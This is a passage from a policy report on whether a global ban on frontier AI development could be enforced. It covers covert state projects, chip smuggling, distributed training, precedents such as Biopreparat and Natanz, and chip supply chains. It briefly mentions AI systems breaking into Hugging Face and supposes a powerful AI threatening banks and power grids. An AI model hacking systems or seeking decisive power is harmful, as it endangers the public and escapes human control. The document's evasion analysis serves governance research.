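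The government would have a stronger legal case if it banned experiments, classified its own research or refused to fund the work. Courts could therefore uphold a ban on large training runs even if they struck down a ban on discussing them. The government can also issue secrecy orders for patent applications. Gross counts 1,171 such orders between 2005 and 2015, out of 5.8 million applications.

### Cutting off public money

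Withdrawing grants can slow a field quickly, but the effect may not last if others can still fund it. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Private money could still pay for work on new ones. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) compared later research based on 16 key stem-cell papers with research based on 51 papers about RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. The new rule did not affect RNA interference research, and scientists in the United States had made breakthroughs in both fields in 1998. The study also compared American output with output elsewhere in each field.

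In 2002 and 2003, American stem-cell output was about 59% lower than the comparison predicted. From 2004 to 2007 it was only 29% lower, and by 2007 the gap was too small to detect. The most prestigious universities recovered almost completely, while others lagged. Harvard, for instance, set up a stem-cell institute in 2004 that had received about $50 million from donors by 2006. Work with foreign co-authors was unaffected after 2001.

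*Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune*, an opinion piece in The Scientist, argued that the restrictions had increased research worldwide by attracting money from states, companies and philanthropists. Furman and colleagues found no clear sign of a worldwide increase compared with research on RNA interference, but their results do support the claim that the restrictions attracted replacement money.

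The recovery of American stem-cell research is a poor guide to the effects of a global AI ban, which would also outlaw private funding and leave few foreign partners. It is a better guide to what would happen if one country withdrew public money from AI and did nothing else. In that case, AI researchers would need much less than the three years stem-cell scientists took to start recovering, because companies already pay for most frontier research.

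### How much an illegal laboratory could raise

AI companies now spend far more than any stem-cell institute. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent roughly $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it for AI data centres. An illegal laboratory could not sell shares, borrow from a bank or sign up business customers, though a rich sympathiser might fund it.

At 2025 prices, $50 million would buy about 1,600 H100s, if anyone would sell them. In six months, these could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, which is ten times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, but a run as large as GPT-4.5's would take them about ten years. Completing a run a hundred times larger than GPT-4.5's within a year would take about 1.6 million H100s, and the chips alone would cost about $50 billion. One wealthy donor could therefore pay for a serious breach of a treaty, but probably not for AGI unless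 someone found much better methods.

Illegal businesses can raise very large sums. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, estimated that Americans spent nearly $150 billion on illegal drugs in 2016. But drug dealers have something to sell from the start, whereas a secret laboratory might spend money for years before it had anything better than the models already available for free. If it then sold access, any customer could report it.

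This is a good reason to expect a ban to work largely by removing profit. Gross's results also support this. Companies with a large share of their inventions ordered secret tended to stop patenting in the affected technologies, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Small companies reacted most. At DuPont, the largest American chemical company, almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in its product catalogues for 1944 and 1946.

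But companies with government research contracts mostly stayed in the affected fields. This supports the usual reply to the argument about profit, that a state wanting AGI for military power does not need customers. The Manhattan Project had no commercial product, yet it spent about $2 billion during the war, roughly $30 billion in today's money.

The loss of commercial funding would still affect a state. Private customers now pay for much of the chip industry's research and for the work that gives thousands of engineers their experience. A government working in secret would have to pay for more of this itself, or get by with older chips and fewer people. The United States and China could each afford a $50 billion project, but most other countries would struggle to.

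The ban would also have to be broad enough to remove the profit motive. If governments capped training runs but left research on methods legal, a company could no longer beat its competitors by buying more chips for training. Better methods would become more valuable, and companies might move money from chips to researchers. Even under MIRI's stricter draft, customers would keep paying to use existing models, so chipmakers would still have a reason to improve their products within the treaty's limits.

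### Secrecy or full transparency

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a slowdown, would keep publication and end commercial secrecy. As a METR researcher describes it on the blog Planned Obsolescence, anyone could see almost everything that an AI company's own researchers see, including training code and experimental results, and could run the same experiments. Customers' data would stay private, and so would the models' parameters, which even the company's researchers could not access.

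The METR researcher had just assessed the danger of AI companies losing control of their models, and found the present system frustrating. METR had to justify each question in advance. The companies' lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers, and for months only a few people at METR could discuss them. If the companies were fully transparent, researchers at their competitors could notice a dangerous practice and object immediately. The researcher admits that governments would have to force the companies to give up extremely valuable secrets, and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China.

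Plan A accepts that secret projects would get any new algorithm as soon as it became public. It tries to limit the damage by reducing companies' reward for finding new algorithms, which they could not keep to themselves. Regulators would also encourage improvements that are hard to copy, such as huge collections of training tasks or software designed for a particular kind of chip.

Critics reply that the transformer and many earlier breakthroughs spread because researchers shared them freely, so a ban should stop that sharing. One critic would also make it illegal to found an AI laboratory, invest in one or pay anyone to do AI research. A supporter of Plan A was open to stricter rules if they became politically possible and someone found a way to reduce their drawbacks.

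The earlier estimates suggest how much a secret project could gain from transparency. With training runs held to 1% of today's largest, AGI would be delayed by 6.7 years if the project could use methods that the rest of the world was improving threefold a year, and by 25 years if it had to rely on a tenth of today's research effort. The difference would be smaller in practice, because Plan A would slow research on methods too. It would also be smaller for a group with few chips if Gundlach and colleagues are right that most of the gains from better methods appear only in large training runs.

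Secrecy is therefore more useful under a ban that stops most research than under one that moves it into approved laboratories. In the second case, if AI research followed the same pattern as Gross's wartime inventions, the approved laboratories would advance almost as fast as before, with fewer outsiders to point out their mistakes.

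## Secret continuation by a state that has signed

A government could sign the treaty, close its public laboratories and run another in secret. Unlike a private group, it would have a state budget and power over the officials and companies that might otherwise report the project. It would still need chips, electricity, buildings and skilled people, and those people would have to keep quiet for years.

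### What a covert project needs

In one branch of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario, a Chinese covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. At 2025 prices, that many H100s would cost about $16 billion. They would draw roughly 700 megawatts with their servers and cooling, about as much as 600,000 American homes use on average. At 32 chips per rack, they would fill nearly 16,000 racks. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a project in 2030 might need less than half the power, but it would still use as much as an aluminium smelter.

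The project would need relatively few researchers. DeepSeek credited about 200 people on its V3 model. But builders, technicians, guards and suppliers would probably outnumber the researchers many times over.

At the usual 40% efficiency, a project of this size would exceed the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty in less than an hour and a half. It could repeat the training of GPT-4.5 in about 12 days.

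### How many chips a state could hide

The scenario's supplement on covert projects, published in July 2026, estimates that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power by the start of the deal without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This is an 80% interval, and the median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does so competently, and that the United States competently carries out the tracking policies in Plan A.

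The AI Futures Project assumes the world will have about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. On that assumption, its interval for a covert project runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 1.5 million, or 0.75% of the world total. The covert project in the story has about 0.25%, a third of that median.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that most AI chips are in data centres too large to hide, and that governments could trace most of the others through the records of companies such as Nvidia and its manufacturer, TSMC. He says this would account for 98.5% of existing chips, leaving 1.5% missing. That is close to the top of the 80% interval, so it is a cautious figure rather than the central estimate. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads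 the AI Futures Project, similarly say that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare.

Neither the interval, which covers chips that China could divert without being caught by the start of the deal, nor the median of 1.5 million accounts for later detection. The project's slow progress in the story also assumes that nobody finds it once it is running. The AI Futures Project thinks someone would very probably find a project of that size, but it is more confident that new verification technology would settle the matter by 2040. Its members had different intuitions about covert projects and say they remain substantially uncertain.

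### Whether that would be enough

The argument that a covert project would be too small to matter rests on its share of the world's chips. In the scenario, about half of the 200 million chips are used for AI research and development, so a covert project with 500,000 would have one chip for every 200 used openly. One reader calculated that the covert project would reach superintelligence in about 2044, compared with 2031 in the branch where the United States races ahead, and asked why a year's remaining work should take more than a decade. The AI Futures Project answered that much of the progress comes from computing power, of which the covert project has very little. Astral Codex Ten likewise reports that the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to produce an AI that could give China a decisive advantage.

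The opposing argument is that the absolute number of chips matters, because the computation AGI requires doesn't depend on how many chips other people own. The table applies the earlier delay formula to covert projects of different sizes. It assumes that AGI needs a hundred times the computation used to train GPT-4.5, and that a project spends a tenth of each year's computation on its main training run and the rest on experiments.

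| H100-equivalents | Share of 200 million | Years to AGI if methods improve 3× a year | Years to AGI if they improve 1.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.1% | 4.0 | 10.8 |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 3.1 | 8.5 |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 2.1 | 5.8 |
| 2.8 million | 1.4% | 1.6 | 4.3 |

If AGI needed ten thousand times GPT-4.5's computation, the project would take 4.2 years longer at the faster rate and 11.4 years longer at the slower one. A project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would then need 7 to 20 years. "More than a decade" is therefore plausible if AGI is far off and research has slowed a lot, but optimistic if AGI is close, so people who expect AGI soon have the most reason to worry about covert projects.

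The date of the deal matters for the same reason. A member of the scenario's team considers covert projects much more worrying if the deal starts after AI has begun to automate AI research. A government could then copy an advanced model before the ban and secretly use it to research AI methods.

A discovery that made AGI possible with much less computation would help a covert project even more. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a commenter asks whether the group's model allows for a rush to build an AI that learns as the brain does. By some estimates the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly what one H100 can do. If anyone knew how to program them, 1.5 million H100-equivalents might run more than a million human-level minds. The reply was that sudden advances that need far less computation than frontier AI have been rare, and that Plan A would not make people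 search for them harder than they do now. Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest past gains depended on large training runs, which supports this reply but is weak evidence about an approach unlike today's neural networks.

### What chip smuggling shows

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and the number smuggled in anyway gives some idea of how many chips a government can lose track of. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 were smuggled into China in 2024, though the number could have been from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

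Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. About 480,000 of them arrived in 2025, three times the 2024 figure. The median estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

Epoch AI reached this estimate by combining the results of two methods, with more weight on the first. First, it added up the chips that had gone missing according to indictments and press investigations, then corrected for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave a median of 530,000. Second, it multiplied the estimated number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each sells, then adjusted for chips that bypass dealers, which gave 700,000.

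Known allegations account for almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, so more than half of the estimated total has never been publicly reported. The size of this unreported share depends heavily on how often smugglers get caught. Epoch AI assumed a rate of about 25%, based partly on evidence from tax evasion and corporate fraud, but considered rates from 10% to 80%.

Two cases make up nearly 90% of the known allegations. In one, American prosecutors accuse several employees of Supermicro, a server manufacturer, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company. Epoch AI counts these as 141,000 H100-equivalents, although prosecutors explicitly allege in the indictment only that servers worth $510 million reached China. In the other, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Asharq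 Al-Awsat reports that US authorities are investigating Megaspeed for suspected smuggling. Courts have not yet tested most of the allegations, though in a smaller case a plea deal covers about 1,800 H100s believed to have reached China.

The smuggled chips amounted to about 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, twice the top of the AI Futures Project's range, and the unreported ones alone came to around 1.6%. This comparison probably overstates what a covert project could obtain, because smugglers had at least two years and faced much weaker controls than Plan A would impose. Most buyers also had no need to hide the chips once they were in China. According to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*, local authorities in Xinjiang and Qinghai approved construction at the planned sites, and about 70% of the computing capacity would be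 in one state-owned centre. A government breaking a treaty would have to hide such plans from journalists.

The comparison understates the risk in other ways. A covert project could also use chips that its government had bought legally or made at home, which made up about two-thirds of China's stock, and an intelligence service could help it. Buckley and Barnes report in *China's spies set sights on AI semiconductors years before Nvidia scandal* that China's Ministry of State Security has run a campaign for at least two years to help Chinese companies acquire and smuggle advanced chips, led by a team that answers directly to the minister. The report relies on unnamed officials from outside China, and Beijing has rejected related accusations of spying on Nvidia as fabricated.

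If the world's stock of chips grows to 200 million, all the chips smuggled by the end of 2025 would be only 0.3% of it, but still more than the covert project in the scenario has. The evidence so far makes the upper half of the AI Futures Project's range more likely than the lower half, unless governments start tracing chips well before they sign a deal.

### Spreading the work over many sites

Most monitoring plans concentrate on large data centres, which developers may come to need less. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research, describes work at Google DeepMind that cut the bandwidth needed for training across distant sites about a hundredfold. Each site trains its own copy of the model and only occasionally exchanges updates with the others. Clark warns that this method undermines the common assumption in AI policy that monitoring large data centres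 and cloud services is enough to control development.

In an early public example from late 2024, the American start-up Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, using chips on three continents. That takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP, enough to require approval under MIRI's draft but less than a three-thousandth of what GPT-4.5, a frontier model, took. DeepMind's improvement came about two months later, so the gap between distributed and frontier runs may have narrowed since.

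Spreading chips out doesn't reduce the number a project needs. A government would need 31,250 sites to assemble 500,000 H100s in groups of 16, the most that MIRI's draft would allow outside monitored facilities. Even with 1,000 chips at each site, it would need 500 sites, all with their own power supply and maintenance staff. In the standard method of training across separate sites, each site also has to hold a complete copy of the model, which would limit a group of 16 H100s to models of roughly 80 billion parameters.

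Distributed training therefore makes a data centre's size a less useful warning sign, but a covert project would still need the same chips, and it would need more people at more sites. A state that already had 500,000 unrecorded chips would gain more from distributed training than one that still had to obtain them.

### Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme

The Soviet Union showed that a government can run a very large secret programme in violation of a treaty that nobody verifies. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides for no routine inspections. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

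The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, but many Soviet officials assumed it was still making them. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biologist, also persuaded the Soviet leadership that the new science of genetic engineering had military uses. In 1973 and 1974, after signing the treaty, the Soviet government created Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation that developed vaccines and medicines. It made some, but its main purpose was to develop weapons from diseases such as plague, anthrax and smallpox.

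Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that it employed more than 30,000 people at about 40 sites. The army also had its own laboratories. Alibek had run a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, which he said could produce 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year if war came.

An accident nearly exposed the wider programme. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from an army laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed infected meat. American intelligence agencies suspected a weapons laboratory, but Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the US government, found the meat story plausible. He could not investigate in the city until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. His team showed that most victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory on the same day.

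*What Plan A Cannot Verify* identifies the same weakness in verifying an AI treaty. Monitoring produces evidence, but someone still has to decide whether missing computing power is an accounting error or a sign of a covert project. People outside the Soviet Union knew about the Sverdlovsk deaths within a year but argued over the cause for more than a decade.

Much stronger evidence came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, travelled to Paris, contacted the British and defected. Britain and the United States confronted Mikhail Gorbachev privately and sent a team to several Soviet sites in January 1991. Soviet officials there denied making weapons. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, after it had violated the treaty for 17 years.

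Biopreparat lasted so long because other countries had no right to inspect it, and because much of its equipment, such as fermenters, could have been used to make vaccines. The Soviet state also controlled the press and decided who could travel abroad. An AI treaty could give other countries the right to inspect, but data centres, like fermenters, have many peaceful uses.

The secrecy record is harder to interpret. If Biopreparat employed 30,000 people for 15 years, it had one decisive defection in 450,000 person-years. At that rate, a covert AI project with 1,000 staff would have about a 2% chance of a decisive defection in a decade. But most of Biopreparat's workers knew little about its purpose. If only one in a hundred knew enough to convince a foreign government, and everyone in the AI project did, the chance would be about 89%. One defection is too little evidence to tell which figure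 is closer. A project could also replace many of its engineers with AI agents, which would leave fewer people who could talk.

### Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz

Iran kept its nuclear research secret for even longer but failed to hide the factory it built afterward. In 1970 it had ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires inspections of a country's nuclear material. In 1985 it secretly began work on centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium for use in reactors or bombs. It later bought designs and parts from the network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan.

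Around 2000 Iran started building an enrichment plant near Natanz, with underground halls for about 50,000 centrifuges. An exiled opposition group revealed the site at a press conference in Washington in August 2002, though Western intelligence agencies were reportedly already watching it. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited in February 2003, and their samples were later found to contain particles of highly enriched uranium, which Iran had not declared.

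Iran said that the particles came from contaminated imported parts, and later evidence largely supported this. But Iran also had to admit that it had secretly tested centrifuges with uranium. That November the agency reported that the enrichment programme had gone on for 18 years. Iran temporarily suspended enrichment, and American intelligence later concluded that Iran had stopped designing a weapon in the autumn of 2003.

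The size of the plant and the inspectors' right to take samples decided the case. Small-scale research had escaped notice for 17 years despite regular visits by inspectors, but the plant became public within about two years of the start of construction. In a covert AI project, research on methods might likewise stay hidden much longer than a data centre with 500,000 chips. But training leaves no physical residue like uranium particles, so inspectors who arrived after the records were erased might find only a building full of ordinary servers.

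Under the rules Iran had accepted at the time, it did not have to declare Natanz until 180 days before bringing in nuclear material, so building the plant was not necessarily illegal, although the secret uranium tests were. An AI treaty that prohibited only training would have a similar gap, because a government could lawfully build an undeclared data centre and break the treaty only when it started a training run.

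### Whether a small project matters more once everyone else has stopped

A covert project with 100,000 chips might gain little if other countries kept improving their AI, but a great deal if they had all stopped. The AI Futures Project raises this objection to plans that would shut down AI development and dismantle the chip industry. In its example, countries are still negotiating in 2040 over how to restart AI development safely. By then, a covert project has made its methods ten to a hundred times as efficient as they were in 2030 and is a few years from automating AI research. Under Plan A, the rest of the world would have expert-level AI by that time.

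A critic in the same discussion who favours dismantling the chip industry replies that a powerful AI would have fewer resources in a world without that industry. It would need to build factories, robots and more chips before it could threaten other countries, and they would probably notice. Under Plan A, it might gain control of huge data centres and robot factories that already existed. The critic thinks there is a better than 70% chance that spies would discover the covert project, and that other governments would then attack it.

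This reply is weaker if an AI could do serious damage without robots. The AI systems that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 needed only a network connection, and an AI that was much better at breaking into computers could threaten banks, power grids and weapons systems. If other countries had stopped developing AI, their defences might depend on older models and human experts. They could disconnect important systems to try to protect them, but only if they knew about the threat in time.

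The critic also expects the United States and China to be too frightened of AI to cheat after agreeing to destroy so much of their own industry. Another participant objects that even if both wanted strict limits, each would still gain power by building an AI slightly more capable than the treaty allowed. The critic answers that countries sometimes keep their promises even when they would gain by breaking them. Biopreparat is a discouraging precedent. Soviet leaders knew how dangerous biological weapons were, but many believed that the Americans were cheating, which helped to justify a Soviet programme.

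A general halt would make a covert project more valuable but also slower, because the project would lose access to new published methods and could not easily replace its chips. Most of the chips would probably last longer than the five years or so that the critic suggests. During 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 H100s, Meta recorded roughly 220 faults in the chips or their memory. Even if every fault had been permanent, the failure rate would be about 9% a year, leaving 62% of the chips working after five years and 39% after ten.

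Under the table's assumptions, a project that began with 100,000 H100s would need about 12.5 years to reach AGI if methods improved 1.5-fold a year and no chips failed. At the same rate of improvement, it would need about 16 years if 9% of the chips failed each year and were not replaced, and it would never reach AGI if all the chips failed after five years. If methods improved threefold a year, it would finish in about five years, as the last of those chips were wearing out.

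## Starting afresh outside the ban

In green-field development, a state or group with no frontier laboratory builds an AI programme from nothing. A government might build a whole AI industry, with chip factories, data centres and trained staff, which would take years and a great deal of money. Or a few people might find a method that needs so little computing power that they could use machines they already owned. A state that refused to sign the ban would not have to hide its work, but it would need another source of chips because the signatories would no longer sell to it.

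### What a new chip industry would need

Chipmaking begins with lithography, in which a machine uses light to project a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The machine produces this light by firing lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second and focuses it with mirrors that take months to make, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). Each EUV machine costs about $250 million. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and it relies on Carl Zeiss in Germany for the optics.

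A fabrication plant then builds the circuit layer by layer. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants can run the process behind most AI chips. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that deliver data fast enough to keep it busy. Three companies make HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. TSMC also dominates the packaging that joins memory to processor. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds no alternative to TSMC's packaging at a comparable scale.

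*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that Japan is a leading source of wafers and of the light-sensitive chemicals that coat them, and that the United States is especially strong in chip-design software. Between them, the governments of the Netherlands, Germany, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States have authority over the main suppliers. A ban enforced by these six governments would leave a newcomer without a modern chip industry, even if a hundred other countries did not join.

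Getting electricity is the easiest step for a newcomer, because almost every country already generates it. Even so, 500,000 H100s would use about 700 megawatts, roughly a quarter of North Korea's average output. A state that needed new gas-fired plants would have few suppliers to choose from, because three companies, in the United States, Germany and Japan, make most of the world's large turbines.

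MIRI's draft treaty uses these bottlenecks. Its members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to states outside the agreement. The Executive Council would have to unanimously approve equipment sales between members, since a country might join, build a chip industry and then withdraw. China would object to Taiwan signing as a state, but Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already follows the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without belonging to it, and accepts international inspectors under a separate arrangement with the United States.

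Under the draft, outsiders could by default rent monitored chips inside member states, though Scher and colleagues say members could stop this. Outsiders would also keep any chips they had already bought. The United Arab Emirates, for example, is building one of the world's largest AI data-centre sites with American partners. If it stayed outside the ban, it could start with imported chips and would need its own chip industry only to replace or add to them.

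### China's attempt to make its own chips

China has been trying to copy this supply chain for years. The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to block sales of EUV machines to China, and ASML says it has never sold one there. In 2019 the Chinese government began recruiting chip experts from abroad, with signing bonuses of $420,000 or more. By early 2025 a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. Former ASML engineers worked there under false names, using parts from old ASML machines. Two people familiar with the project told Reuters that the prototype produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government's target for a working chip was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

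Other experts expect it to take much longer. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source that it said was 90% Chinese-made. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, reports that it produced 15 watts. ASML needed about 250 watts for mass production. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reports that experts doubt China can develop a commercially viable machine within the next decade. The South Korean specialists Jo interviewed suspect that such announcements are partly meant to attract funding and persuade Washington that its export controls are futile.

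ASML's history supports the longer estimate. It built a working prototype in 2001, and the first commercial chips came in 2019. China has the advantage of knowing the technology works, but a first working chip in 2030 would still come 11 years after the recruitment drive began. Reliable mass production would take longer.

China has made more progress with deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, an older technology. A state-owned company in Shanghai has begun producing immersion DUV machines, the most capable kind, and plans to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. ASML makes 130 a year, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). SMEE, one of the firms whose teams joined the Shanghai company, had been working on lithography since 2002.

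High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is another bottleneck. No Chinese company yet makes it in volume, as Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*. Since the United States restricted HBM exports in December 2024, Chinese chipmakers have increasingly bought it on the grey market, typically at several times the normal price. The shortage helped push the price of Huawei's most advanced AI card above 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), 20% to 50% more than two months earlier, according to The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*.

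Few other countries could do even as well as China, which has a huge electronics industry and thousands of engineers on the EUV project. China can also still buy ASML's less advanced machines, and it accounted for about 16% of ASML's sales in the first half of 2026. A non-signatory cut off from every supplier would have none of these advantages.

But China already produces AI chips without being independent. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) puts the production capacity of Chinese companies such as Huawei at 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025, and cites a forecast that it will fall to 2.2% in 2027. Nvidia produces several million H100-equivalents a year, so 5% of that is probably hundreds of thousands, which is as many as the covert project in the *AI 2040* scenario has.

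A newcomer does not need the latest chipmaking machines either. TSMC made Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip of 2020, without EUV, and by outside estimates OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s. If export controls covered only EUV, a newcomer could therefore still train models of that class. A state could probably train larger ones if it could pay for the extra chips and electricity, since it takes roughly three A100s to do the work of one H100. To prevent this, governments would have to restrict DUV machines as well, which factories also use to make chips for cars and household appliances.

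### How much time a partial ban would buy

Scher and colleagues estimate that a partial ban would cause a delay of about six months if only the United States paused, and a couple of years if China did too. They base this on a chart by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, comparing the best models from each country over time. The chart is reasonable evidence of how far behind other countries were in 2025, but weaker evidence of how they would do alone. Chinese companies have learned from American papers and models, and many have trained on American chips. Once they caught up, they would have to make the next advances themselves.

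The delay to AGI could therefore be longer than these estimates. In the earlier illustration, AGI is 1.7 years away without a ban. A follower six months behind has 2.2 years of work left at the leaders' present pace. If it works at half that pace, it will need 4.4 years, and AGI will be delayed by 2.7 years. The table gives the delay at three speeds.

| Who stops | Lag of the next developer | Delay at the leaders' pace | At half that pace | At a fifth |
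|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 6 months | 0.5 years | 2.7 years | 9.3 years |
| United States and China | 2 years | 2 years | 5.7 years | 16.8 years |

The next developer's speed matters more than its starting point. That speed would depend mostly on chips, so it matters a lot whether the six supplier governments join the ban. The countries closest behind China, such as France and South Korea, are American allies with a lot to lose from sanctions. States more willing to defy both Washington and Beijing, such as North Korea, are much further behind.

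Scher and colleagues give no source for their estimate that scrapping the chips and their supply chain might set a country back by a decade or more. The histories of ASML and China's toolmakers suggest that the estimate is reasonable, and perhaps too low for a country with no chip industry. A country that still had experienced engineers and settled for 2020 technology might take less time.

### Pakistan and North Korea

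Two poor countries have built nuclear weapons against the wishes of the great powers, so poverty and sanctions alone might not stop a determined state. Pakistan's leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, started its weapons programme in January 1972, after Pakistan lost a war with India. At about that time A. Q. Khan, whose network later supplied Iran, began working for a Dutch company that helped develop centrifuges. He copied designs and lists of suppliers, returned home at the end of 1975, and soon ran his own laboratory at Kahuta. His buyers ordered parts from companies across Western Europe, often legally, because export rules covered complete centrifuges better than their components.

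The Kahuta plant first enriched uranium in 1978. According to Khan's written account, China then supplied a bomb design and 50 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, enough for two bombs. By the mid-1980s, about 12 years after Bhutto's decision, Pakistan could probably build a weapon, though it did not test one until 1998. In 1979 the United States responded to the programme by cutting off aid, but resumed it after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan and American officials needed Pakistan's help.

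North Korea took longer. The Soviet Union trained North Korean scientists and supplied a small research reactor, which started up in 1965. Around 1980 North Korea began building a larger reactor that could produce plutonium, based on a British design from the 1950s whose details were public, and it started up in 1986. An agreement with the United States froze plutonium production from 1994 to 2002, and North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006, about 26 years after it began building the larger reactor. Khan had meanwhile supplied nearly two dozen centrifuges, according to Pakistan's former president Pervez Musharraf. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall that it said held 2,000 centrifuges.

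North Korea's nuclear programme survived a famine, the loss of Soviet support and years of sanctions. If the government decided it needed AGI to survive, economic pressure would probably not change its mind.

Chips would be much harder to copy than centrifuges. Khan's first centrifuge design had about a hundred parts, many of which a good machine shop could make, while an EUV machine has about 100,000 parts from thousands of suppliers. Both countries also had help from governments that did not fully share the aim of stopping them, including China, which did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992. Under an AI ban that both the United States and China enforced, a newcomer would struggle to find a backer that could offer comparable help.

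Pakistan and North Korea built nuclear weapons by copying a technology that had worked since 1945. A new AI programme could copy existing models, many of them free to download, but nobody has yet built AGI for it to copy. It would have to make the remaining discoveries itself, probably with fewer good researchers than the banned laboratories had.

### AGI on ordinary computers

If AGI needed very little computing power, controlling the supply chain would not help. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one participant argues that as long as researchers can communicate freely, they will probably find and publish an algorithm that could make AI superhuman on modest hardware. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, has argued that much of the human brain runs on a fairly simple general method of learning. He thinks someone who worked out that method might go quickly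 from unimpressive results to superintelligence, using few chips.

The brain is the best evidence that this is possible. If it performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs about 6 × 10²³ in its first twenty years, which is less than the 10²⁴ FLOP at which MIRI's draft prohibits training. Sixteen H100s could perform that many in a little over a year at the optimistic speed that Scher and colleagues assume, or in about three years at the slower rate used earlier. About six of the fastest gaming cards of 2022 match one H100 in raw speed, so a hundred of them would also be enough. Joseph Carlsmith, who reviewed the evidence in 2020, thought that anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second was plausible. Over twenty years, the lowest rate would give a total below the level at which the draft requires permission, and the highest would give about 60 times the cap.

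This calculation covers only speed. The brain has around 10¹⁴ connections, and storing one byte for each would take the memory of about 1,250 H100s. The calculation also leaves out evolution, which shaped the newborn brain over hundreds of millions of years. A programmer might need far more computation to find the right starting point than to train from it. But evolution worked through random mutation and natural selection, and a researcher who understood the brain might skip most of that search.

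Another participant in the same discussion doubts that a small laboratory could build superintelligence this way, saying that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. The participant gives no source, but the figure is close to Gundlach and colleagues' 88%. The longer history of AI supports the same view. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, argued in 2019 that in chess, speech recognition and vision, general methods that used more computation had repeatedly beaten methods built on human insight.

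Both points are weaker evidence about an entirely different approach. Researchers developed today's methods while computation was getting cheaper every year, so they had more reason to look for methods that could use more of it than for one that needed little. Nobody has found such a method yet, but we can't tell from that whether one exists.

### What would settle the disagreement

Small experiments could provide some evidence about whether there is a low-compute route to AGI. Since 2023 the BabyLM Challenge has invited researchers to train language models on at most 100 million words, about as many as a child encounters by age 13. A frontier model trains on roughly 100,000 times as much text. The entries have improved, but they are still far from a 13-year-old's general ability. If one suddenly came close, the case for a low-compute route would be much stronger.

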